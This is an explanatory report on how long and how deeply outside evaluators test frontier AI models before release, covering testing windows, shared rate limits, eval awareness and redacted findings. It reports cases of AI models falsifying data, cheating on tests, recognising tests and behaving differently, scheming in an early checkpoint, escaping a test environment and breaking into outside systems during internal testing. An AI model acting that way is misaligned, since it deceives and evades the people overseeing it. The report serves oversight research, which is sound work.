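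The end of the window is sometimes unclear too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that, at the US government's request, the company first released the three models to a small group of trusted partners. That limited release came on 26 June, the day METR published its evaluation, and general release followed on 9 July. Measuring the window to general release adds 13 days to the time available for testing, though OpenAI's partners were already using the models by then.

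### Have the windows become shorter?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers were getting days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester said OpenAI should become more cautious as its models improved. Some OpenAI researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

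In City AM's account, OpenAI did not dispute the number of days but defended the shorter schedule, saying it still put safety first by using automated tools and testing nearly final versions. Automation is a fair defence for tests that a computer can run and mark, but a weaker one for expert red-teaming, where people study the model's answers and think of something new to try. The complaint about biology seems inconsistent with OpenAI's more recent practice, since its card for Astra reports eight current biology tests as well as SecureBio's work.

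METR's published windows fit the Financial Times account well up to that point. METR had six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5. But OpenAI released o3 in the same month as the article, after METR had spent about three weeks on it and a smaller related model. METR then had three weeks with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. So for METR and OpenAI, the evaluator and developer with the most figures, the windows got longer in 2025 and then shortened somewhat.

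The long access periods of earlier years are harder to establish. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before it released GPT-4, but miclchen notes that it didn't say how long each expert had access. The 2.5 months for GPT-4o is an inference from the dates of the whole red-teaming programme, which continued for over a month after launch, and individual testers may have had far less time. Comparing a whole programme with METR's six days on o1-preview exaggerates the fall in access time, because METR was one organisation running its own tests.

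There is some sign that evaluation windows shortened after August 2025. No later window in the table reaches three weeks, and only METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max exceed eight days. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with its successor, but CAISI's window stayed at a week for both models.

These figures are too few to establish a trend. Most of the recent short windows were for AISI, CAISI, Apollo and SecureBio, while the longer ones in 2025 were all METR's. The apparent decline could partly reflect a change in who reported a figure. METR gave no length for GPT-5.6 Sol, and if it had three weeks again, much of the pattern would disappear. The record does support the claim that windows are usually short and vary a lot between evaluators, even for the same model.

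### Sharing a connection with other testers

Testers made a similar complaint to Axios in July 2026. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some of them were getting far less time than before, "in some cases just days instead of weeks". Axios didn't name these testers or list the models, so their statement can't fill a gap in the table. They have an interest in asking for more time, but they also have a reason to keep quiet, since they depend on developers for access. Apollo got three days with Astra soon afterwards, which is consistent with their account.

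They told Axios about a second problem, which is separate from how many days evaluators get. Evaluators usually reach an unreleased model through an API endpoint, a connection that lets their software send it requests. Developers set a rate limit, which caps how much anyone can send over the connection in a given time. Researchers often have to share one connection with other testers, so they soon reach the cap and can't finish a large evaluation before release.

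A one-week testing window can become too short when evaluators share a connection to the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that each evaluator needs 1,000 test runs and the connection can handle 20 an hour. One evaluator using it alone would finish in 50 hours, or just over two days. Four evaluators sharing it equally would get five runs an hour each and need 200 hours, or more than eight days.

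Fast access can partly make up for a short evaluation period. According to OpenAI, Apollo had three days with Astra, including two days of "high-throughput access" to a checkpoint whose written reasoning it could see. One of its tests was a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, in which Astra could falsify the data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of the basic version. Apollo found no falsified labels in 20,000 runs of another version, in which the prompts explained the harm that bad data would do.

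With a tight rate limit, Apollo would probably have missed this behaviour, which appeared in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a sample of 100 runs has about a 16% chance of including even one case. Apollo had used 100 runs for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which was enough to notice a problem only because Sol falsified labels in 36 of them. Evaluators need more runs to find rarer behaviours, and a longer access window helps only if the rate limit allows enough runs.

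A developer doesn't face the same limits when it tests its own model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release. It spent over 700,000 hours of chip time searching automatically for ways round them, equivalent to running about 2,100 chips day and night for two weeks. The figure gives some support to OpenAI's 2025 argument that automation lets it do more in less time, but the evaluators who talked to Axios were short of this sort of capacity.

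Outside evaluators also have to do much of their work before they get access. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test. His team would need unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks short windows, restricted connections and costly tests all result from companies giving access voluntarily. He said of the companies, "you have to stay on their good side".

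### A new model every few weeks

Developers would find it harder to give evaluators long windows if they released models so often that the windows overlapped. The next table compares some disclosed windows with the time since an earlier model from the same developer. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* dates that model to 5 March 2026. R&D World puts GPT-5.5 two weeks after Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, which would be late April.

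| Model | Time since earlier model | Evaluator's window | Window as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48 days after GPT-4.5 | METR, 15 to 21 days | 31 to 44% |
| GPT-5 | 113 days after o3 | METR, 21 days | 19% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 104 days after GPT-5 | METR, 14 days | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56 days after Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, 8 days | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 days after Opus 4.5 | AISI, 3 working days | 4% |
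| GPT-5.5 | About 7 weeks after GPT-5.4 | SecureBio, 8 days | About 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69 days after the GPT-5.6 preview | Apollo, 3 days | 4% |

Frequent releases don't explain the differences between these windows. METR had one of its longest windows with o3, which came out only 48 days after GPT-4.5. Anthropic took 17 days longer to produce Opus 4.6 than Opus 4.5, yet AISI had less time to test it. A developer with ten weeks between models could presumably give outside evaluators more than three days, unless the version worth testing is finished just before launch. Late completion may well be what limits the windows, because testers want a checkpoint close to the released version, and the developer wants to release that version soon after it is ready.

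The gaps are shorter if smaller releases count. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July 2026. It put updated versions into ChatGPT 28 days later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), and released Astra 28 days after that. On 22 September, 19 days later, it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card. Giving outsiders 20 working days with each of these would have meant testing OpenAI's models almost continuously. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most such evaluations.

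Evaluators also work for several developers, whose launches can coincide. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI released Astra two days later. An evaluator given four weeks before each launch would have been testing both models in the last week of August, along with GPT-6 Sol and Luna. A small organisation might not have enough staff for this, however much access it received. Longer windows would therefore help less than they seem to unless evaluators could also hire more people or leave some models to other evaluators.

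### One evaluator with no window

AISI apparently had no time with Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong reports, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic declined to let the institute test the model before release, which caused concern in the British government. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic had been more open with government researchers a year earlier, when it said it had given them versions from several stages of development, along with internal security information.

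AISI, an experienced tester, had no time with Mythos 5.1 before its release, but other outsiders examined it. Anthropic reports in the system card that an external partner saw the model use a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. The company rated the incident as low in severity.

It isn't clear why Anthropic left AISI out. Only selected American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, but Ticong points out that the same had been true of Mythos 5, which AISI was allowed to test. Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after Mythos 5 attacked real targets during AISI's exercise that summer. That could be part of the reason, though neither side has confirmed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cautions that this may be a single decision rather than a policy. AISI had tested Mythos Preview in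 April and had just tested Astra for OpenAI.

AISI could still study Mythos 5.1 after launch if Anthropic let it, but its findings would come too late to change the safeguards before anyone outside the company depended on them.

### Testing without a launch date

Some evaluators now doubt that the weeks before release are the right time to test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or the developer's own tests. He called external deployment "no longer the important barrier for harm". If he is right, even a long testing period just before release would start too late to prevent that earlier harm.

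METR has partly moved away from testing at each release. It lists twelve reports on model evaluations done in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. None is dated between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, though OpenAI released at least GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in that time. In February and March 2026, METR was instead examining the most capable internal models at four companies, including Google and Meta. It also had private information about how the companies used the models, and one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

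METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that periodic reviews of a whole company look "much more promising" for judging misalignment than reviews of one model at its public release. Evaluators doing such a review don't have to finish before a launch, and they can examine models that the company may never sell.

However, periodic reviews can fall behind new models. METR published the results of its February and March work in May, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. Early access to internal models reduces this delay, but a model finished just after a review would reach the public unreviewed unless somebody also tested it before launch.

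## Is that enough time to support a safety judgment?

A few days can be enough to find a common problem in a model, but not to show that a rare one is absent. Evaluators have to prepare their tests, run them and work out what the results mean, and more computing power speeds up only some of this work. Even a long series of good results can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently in ordinary use.

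### What the work involves

An evaluator starts by getting its software to work with the developer's. The two also have to agree on which checkpoint to test, which safeguards to switch off and whether the evaluator may see the model's written reasoning. They have to repeat some of this work when a newer checkpoint arrives. For example, Anthropic gave Apollo one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January.

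Next, the evaluator adapts old tests or builds new ones. It can do much of this before it gets access, but it may not discover that a test is too easy, or that the model can tell it is being tested, until it runs the test on the model. More computing power does little to shorten this stage or the set-up, because both depend on people.

Computing power helps more with elicitation because, with enough of it, evaluators can try many set-ups at once, though somebody still has to think of them. On one of Anthropic's tests of AI research, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with the standard kind, so an evaluator who tried only the standard kind would have badly underestimated the model.

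Computing power helps most when the evaluator is running the tests. A thousand copies of a task can run at once, but an eight-hour task still takes about eight hours. Some tests also need to be spread over time. Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks in one software test 15 times, and it split the 1,335 runs into three batches at different times so that temporary conditions would not distort the score.

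The evaluator then has to review the transcript of each run, because a score doesn't show how the model got it. The model may have looked up the answer online or tampered with the scoring. An AI model can do the first review. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. People still have to check what the AI reviewer flags and a sample of what it doesn't. They also have to decide what the results justify and write that down, and more computing power can't replace that work.

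According to AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard that miclchen quotes, evaluators often need at least 20 business days (four weeks) for all these stages when a system is substantially new. Few of the access windows that developers and evaluators have disclosed are nearly that long.

Developers are also short of time. Anthropic's staff, working "under time pressure", used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems. A misaligned model could use this work to tamper with the evidence about itself. Anthropic did not think Opus 4.6 posed a significant risk of this, but it warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

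### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an evaluator runs a model n times and never sees it fail. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

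Suppose each run takes eight hours and the evaluator can do ten at once, which makes 30 a day. The table gives the limits for windows of 8 and 28 days, first with tests running throughout and then with four days set aside for set-up, reading and writing.

| Window | Days of running tests | Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit | The same limit per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 8 | 240 | 1.25% | 12,500 |
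| 8 days | 4 | 120 | 2.5% | 25,000 |
| 28 days | 28 | 840 | 0.36% | 3,600 |
| 28 days | 24 | 720 | 0.42% | 4,200 |

The four days of other work take up half of the short window but only a seventh of the long one, so a window 3.5 times as long gives the evaluator six times as many runs.

These are upper limits, not estimates. A model that never fails in 840 runs may never fail, but the evaluator can't rule out about 3,600 failures per million uses, and people use the most popular models far more than a million times. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A developer could accept clumsy refusals at that rate, but not attempts to sabotage a customer's software.

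With more computing power, an evaluator can finish the same number of runs in fewer days. Bringing the limit down to 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 clean runs, which would take 1,000 days at ten runs at a time but eight days at 1,250 at a time. Developers who can't give evaluators more time could therefore give them more capacity, but testers told Axios that their connections were shared and capped.

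Runs are seldom fully independent, though. If an evaluator runs 12 scenarios 20 times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, the 240 runs provide only 12 observations. If no failures appear, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 22%, not 1.25%. Anthropic's main automated audit of Opus 4.6 had about 2,400 runs per model, from roughly 770 different starting instructions. For a failure that never appeared in the audit, the limit would be about 0.13% if all the runs were independent and 0.39% if repeats of an instruction always had the same outcome.

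Missed failures weaken the result too. If the people or models reading the transcripts notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles.

### When the test is unlike real use

The 3/n limit applies only to the kinds of task in the test. In a small pilot separate from its main audit, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 work on a simulated desktop computer with office software. The model went along with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only tests. In one case it filled a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Thousands more text conversations might never have exposed this weakness. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, did about as badly in the same pilot.

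A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 1 to 2% of the time, and experimental models that had gone through reinforcement learning 20.6% of the time. These are different kinds of model, so the two figures don't measure a steady trend. More importantly for safety, he also reported that a model did more covert harm when researchers removed its awareness of the test, and less when they added awareness. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

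AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, and used them to see whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in just 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of the two earlier Claude models AISI used for comparison. That might look reassuring, but the model turned out to be better at spotting tests when AISI asked:

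| What AISI measured | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Anthropic similarly concluded from its own work that Opus 4.6 is good at telling tests from real use and doesn't consistently disclose when it has recognized a test.

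AISI acknowledged that in three days of testing it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, all about sabotaging safety research. It also warned that a model might sabotage very rarely, or wait until it was confident of not getting caught. If a model waits like that, repeating the same tests won't help, because it has the same reason to behave each time.

### Apollo's decision to give no verdict

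Apollo tested the same model but declined to give a formal assessment. In preliminary testing it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. (AISI had found such remarks rare, presumably because the two organisations used different tests.) Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take a significant amount of time to develop. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in their summary that Apollo's testing should not count as evidence either way.

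Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing time was shorter than that. Apollo never said how much time it needed, so nobody can say whether 20 working days would have been enough.

Apollo could have reported only that it had found no egregious misalignment. That would have been true, but many readers would have taken it to mean that the model was safe. Its refusal was more informative, but it left Anthropic without an assessment from an outside specialist in deception when such assessments were becoming harder to do. Anthropic had other evidence, including its own audit, AISI's results and records of how people had used the model in trials.

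More time would help with this problem only if evaluators used it to build more realistic tests or to examine the model's internals. Anthropic did some internal examination of Opus 4.6, repeating several tests while suppressing the model's internal signals that it was being tested. Outside evaluators can't do this if they can only send requests to a model and read its replies. Apollo Research has warned that without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it hard to verify developers' claims about loss of control.

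### Problems that took longer to find

GPT-4 is the best-known example of a late discovery. Testers had six months with the model and found some of its concerning capabilities only two months in, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), which summarises the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Windows Central also reports that testers found dangerous capabilities two months into the tests.

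The two accounts seem to come from the same unnamed source, and neither identifies the capabilities. Testers in 2022 were also working out how to examine such a model for the first time. Someone who knows what GPT-4's testers found can look for it in a new model from the start. The case suggests that people can need two months to think of a danger nobody has looked for before, which is longer than most recent testing windows, but it doesn't show that every model needs that much testing.

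Anthropic found smaller problems after releasing Opus 4.6. Twelve days after the release, it lowered one of the model's test scores because a better detection method had found three more cases of cheating. On day 29, it lowered two scores on a web research test after finding 14 more questions that the model had answered in unintended ways. No score fell by more than 0.3 percentage points, and these were tests of general ability, so the corrections had no bearing on whether the release was safe. But they show that the check for cheating was incomplete when Anthropic published the system card. Undetected cheating matters more in tests of how a model behaves, where evaluators are looking for cheating itself, than in capability tests, where it errs on the safe side by making the model look more able than it is.

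The January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic overlooked until August, is more worrying, because the evidence was already in the company's own transcripts when it released the model. Anthropic had full access, so a longer window would not have helped unless somebody also searched the right transcripts for the right thing.

### The early version of Opus 4

Apollo had found a serious problem quickly in an earlier model. Anthropic hired it to test an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4, and Apollo advised against deploying the model after concluding that it schemed and deceived people too often. Fortune (2025) reported the advice when Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025. When a failure is this common, a few dozen runs can expose it.

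Anthropic released a different version of Opus 4 from the early checkpoint Apollo tested. According to the system card, that checkpoint was far too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up, a fault Anthropic had not yet fixed. Anthropic thought this fault explained most, but not all, of what Apollo saw. Apollo did not think the checkpoint was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

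A reader commenting on the article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* called it "a strange choice" not to bring Apollo back to test the final model, though the same reader thought other companies were far worse because they neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable precautions. The criticism is fair. The early test gave Anthropic time to fix the fault, which a test in the last three days would not have done, but it couldn't show whether the fix worked. An obvious fault can also hide subtler ones, because the evaluator spends its time on the obvious one and attributes everything odd to it. A second round of tests on the repaired model might have found faults that the first round missed.

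### The case for testing quickly

Developers have several replies to the complaint that evaluators get too little time. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered the 2025 criticism by saying the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

One reason for thinking so is that most new models differ only a little from the last one. If millions of people have used the previous model for months without a catastrophe, evaluators can concentrate on what has changed. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 cites experience with earlier models as one reason to expect that the model has no dangerous hidden goals. AEF-1 also reserves its 20 business days for substantially new systems.

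This is a good argument when the step is small, but developers often learn how big it is only from the tests. A comparison with the previous model also misses any fault the two share, such as the weakness Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both had on the simulated desktop. Small steps also add up, so someone has to compare the newest model with a fixed standard from time to time.

The argument that automation can make up for short testing periods is more convincing than it was in 2025. In one audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had 20 AI agents investigate the model at the same time, had another model propose 20 new lines of enquiry from the results, and repeated this about 50 times. A small team of people would need months to do the resulting total of around 1,000 investigations. The agents found, for instance, that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for help making illegal drugs but sometimes complied when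 the same request was written in technical notation.

But a version of Claude Opus 4.5 both carried out and scored Anthropic's main audit. A model may share blind spots with its close relatives, and running it more times won't remove them. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) judged that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was "breaking down" and not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

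A developer can also learn from a staged release, in which a few people use the model before everyone does. Real use partly solves the recognition problem because it isn't a test. For this reason, Joey KL proposed on the forum LessWrong that gradual release become a standard extra layer of assurance, and noted that developers didn't seem to be using it systematically. Anthropic did some of this with Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) lists monitoring of trial use inside and outside the company among the evidence for Anthropic's claim that the model had no dangerous goals.

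This approach can produce a large number of runs. If early users gave a model 10,000 tasks a day (an invented figure) for 13 days, the length of OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, they would produce 130,000 runs. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 23 per million, far below anything in the table for a small evaluator. The calculation works only if somebody would notice a failure. Trusted partners are also unlikely to attack the model as criminals would, so a preview with no reported failures is better evidence about how a model behaves than about whether its safeguards will withstand attacks. Any failure during the preview would also affect real people.

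Monitoring after release works on the same principle. A developer that sees a problem can tighten its filters or withdraw the model, so an imperfect judgment on release day need not be final. This works much better for harms that start small and that the developer can stop than for a single catastrophic use. Withdrawing a model also doesn't help if somebody has already stolen its weights.

New tools and better methods can add to a model's abilities after release, so the UK AISI suggests testing again when they appear and after significant changes to the system itself. A developer that relied on quick tests before release would need to retest in this way, and give outsiders continued access so that they could retest too.

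### Testing during training

All these replies assume that the danger begins when the public gets the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own. Cars and toys, by contrast, mainly endanger the people who buy them, so testing them before release makes sense. METR still thought pre-release tests of AI models were probably necessary, but wanted companies to check for dangerous abilities at least before their staff began using a model widely.

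Hobbhahn already had an example when he argued, in the July 2026 post that Axios quoted, that a misaligned model could do harm before release.

That month, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, played a smaller part, running with fewer safeguards than the public version. OpenAI called the incident "a warning shot". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in response.

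Testing a final checkpoint could not have prevented this, because the model chiefly responsible was never going to be released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point and adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. An evaluator who only sends requests to a finished model can't find out whether the company monitors everything it runs, or how staff respond when they see something alarming.

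OpenAI later found warning signs in a training run that contributed to the research model, during which elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication between AI agents had both become more common. One of its teams had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered.

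This supports Hobbhahn's argument that the weeks before release are too late, but it doesn't show that outsiders would have done better. OpenAI's employees had full access and did not work out what was happening. The company measured the rise in bad behaviour with monitoring tools it had improved after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Still, outsiders with no training schedule to keep might have asked more questions about what the team saw in May.

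METR came close to predicting the incident when it reviewed internal models at OpenAI and three other companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could not yet make such deployments very hard to shut down, but expected this to change substantially within months. It published the report in May, at about the time the first signs appeared at OpenAI, but the warning did not prevent the incident in July.

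### What evaluators could see in a training run

Apollo Research wants outsiders to carry out "training-run assessments", examining intermediate checkpoints, the data and rewards that shaped the model, and what the developer did when something looked wrong. Apollo is particularly concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. A model just learning to scheme may do so clumsily and write down its reasoning, but by the end of training it may have become better at hiding its scheming.

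The developer can make this worse without meaning to. Suppose staff notice that a model's written reasoning contains plans to deceive them, and they train it on examples of more honest-looking reasoning. The plans stop appearing. The training may have removed the motive, or it may only have taught the model not to write it down, and someone who sees only the final checkpoint can't tell which. Seeing the earlier checkpoints would at least show them that the plans had been there.

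Such assessments could also give evaluators more time. Evaluators could work for months while the model was being trained, rather than starting once it was finished and delaying its release.

The practical difficulties are considerable. Training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a developer can't take back a method once an outsider has learned it. Nobody has yet caught a fully fledged schemer in training, so even evaluators with perfect access wouldn't know exactly what to look for. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data from a short stretch between two checkpoints that behave differently. Mid-training results will also go out of date, as they did with Opus 4, so evaluators would still need some time with the finished model.

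In September 2026, frontier developers committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access to training, testing and deployment that an employee has. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the first results. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. They will look at whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' reasoning.

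Four months is much better than the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra, though six people will have a lot to cover. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomes the new access but warns that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators can't see what they need, have too few resources, or find that their results have little influence on what the company decides to do next.

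## Who controls what outside evaluators may say?

A company that gives outside evaluators access to its model usually keeps some control over what they may publish. Even months of access do little for the public if evaluators can't publish what they saw. When readers can't see the evidence behind a "low risk" rating and judge its strength for themselves, they have to rely on someone else's judgment, so they need to know who made it and whether that person was free to reach a different one.

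Readers were better able to judge the evidence in one of METR's 2026 investigations than in another. In August, METR reported on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the report left out METR's prompts and code, but that a careful reader's interpretation of it would be "about as good as mine". In November, METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's published calculations allowed a wide range of speed-ups, so readers can't tell how far the redacted evidence moved METR towards its overall judgment that the speed-up was about 2, or whether another team would have interpreted that evidence the same way.

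### From vetoes to redactions

Until recently, a company could sometimes stop METR from publishing a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) mentions earlier arrangements under which METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. Jurkovic and colleagues started their review of Anthropic's misalignment rating, published on 20 October 2026, under a similar older agreement that gave Anthropic a veto. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and its feedback led only to minor changes in wording and method.

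A veto can mislead readers more than redactions do, even if the company rarely uses it. Suppose evaluators write 20 reviews, five of them unfavourable, and the company blocks three of those five. The public sees 17 reviews, of which two (12%) are unfavourable, when the true share is 25%. Each of the 17 could carry a truthful note that the company redacted nothing. There is no sign that Anthropic ever blocked a METR review, and METR's criticism of the February *Risk Report* came out in May, months before the terms changed. But when a company has a veto, readers have to rely on its restraint, which they can't check.

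On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) pointed out that the company could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both descriptions are accurate, so METR may publish a conclusion while Anthropic withholds some of the non-public evidence for it.

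In the November assessment, METR was free to state its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic itself had not concluded. But readers got much less of the evidence than in earlier reviews. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, METR read an unredacted version and described the redactions to the public (METR, 2026). It later put the number of missing passages at five (METR, 2026). It had also received answers to more than two dozen questions about the report.

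### How METR marks what is missing

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. In its November assessment, METR says that under this approach Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The assessment therefore includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says that this table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

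The table lets readers give less weight to a conclusion that rests on hidden evidence without dismissing the whole assessment, but it can't show whether METR interpreted that evidence well. METR also admits that it can't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic asked it to hide.

Few people inside METR can check such work either. METR (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality for the information it holds. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies have good reason to want this. METR's *Updates* reports two security incidents from earlier in 2026, when attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But this secrecy also means that fewer colleagues could spot a mistake.

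Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This aim is reasonable, since detailed evidence about what speeds up AI research could help a competitor, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact much the same material. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave both reasons in a letter of 4 December to a committee of the British parliament, also describing the information as "highly commercially sensitive". Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

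The committee, which covers business and science, had asked why Anthropic made the redactions. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, but said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

A parliamentary committee doesn't compete with Anthropic, so showing it the evidence would help other developers only if the evidence leaked. For sensitive findings, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the public a summary or a redacted report, and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. The committee is not Anthropic's regulator, so refusing to show it the evidence doesn't contradict that proposal. Still, White's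 letter did not offer the committee a confidential reading or any other way to check METR's judgment.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then make the difficult judgments themselves, and would only have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying. These scientists could also tell which evaluators were competent, which would make it harder for companies to get away with choosing lenient ones.

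Cotra gives another reason that is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they mostly learn about one another's safety methods from what is public. If Anthropic published how it monitors its AI agents, a competitor could copy those methods and become safer, but publishing how its agents speed up research could make a competitor faster. An agreement could treat these two kinds of evidence differently, but METR's subject in November was research speed, so much of its best evidence was probably the kind Anthropic most wanted to hide.

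### What OpenAI, Google and Meta allow

The best public account of the other developers' terms comes from METR's review of internal models in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not require the companies' approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

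The companies still had considerable influence. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, as long as it did so before approving the use of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked its private report. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only where it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

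METR also chose to hold some things back, and says its dependence on good relationships with these companies affected its decisions. One reader commented under the post that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. The lack of a ranking in that report is therefore not evidence that the four companies are equally careful. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

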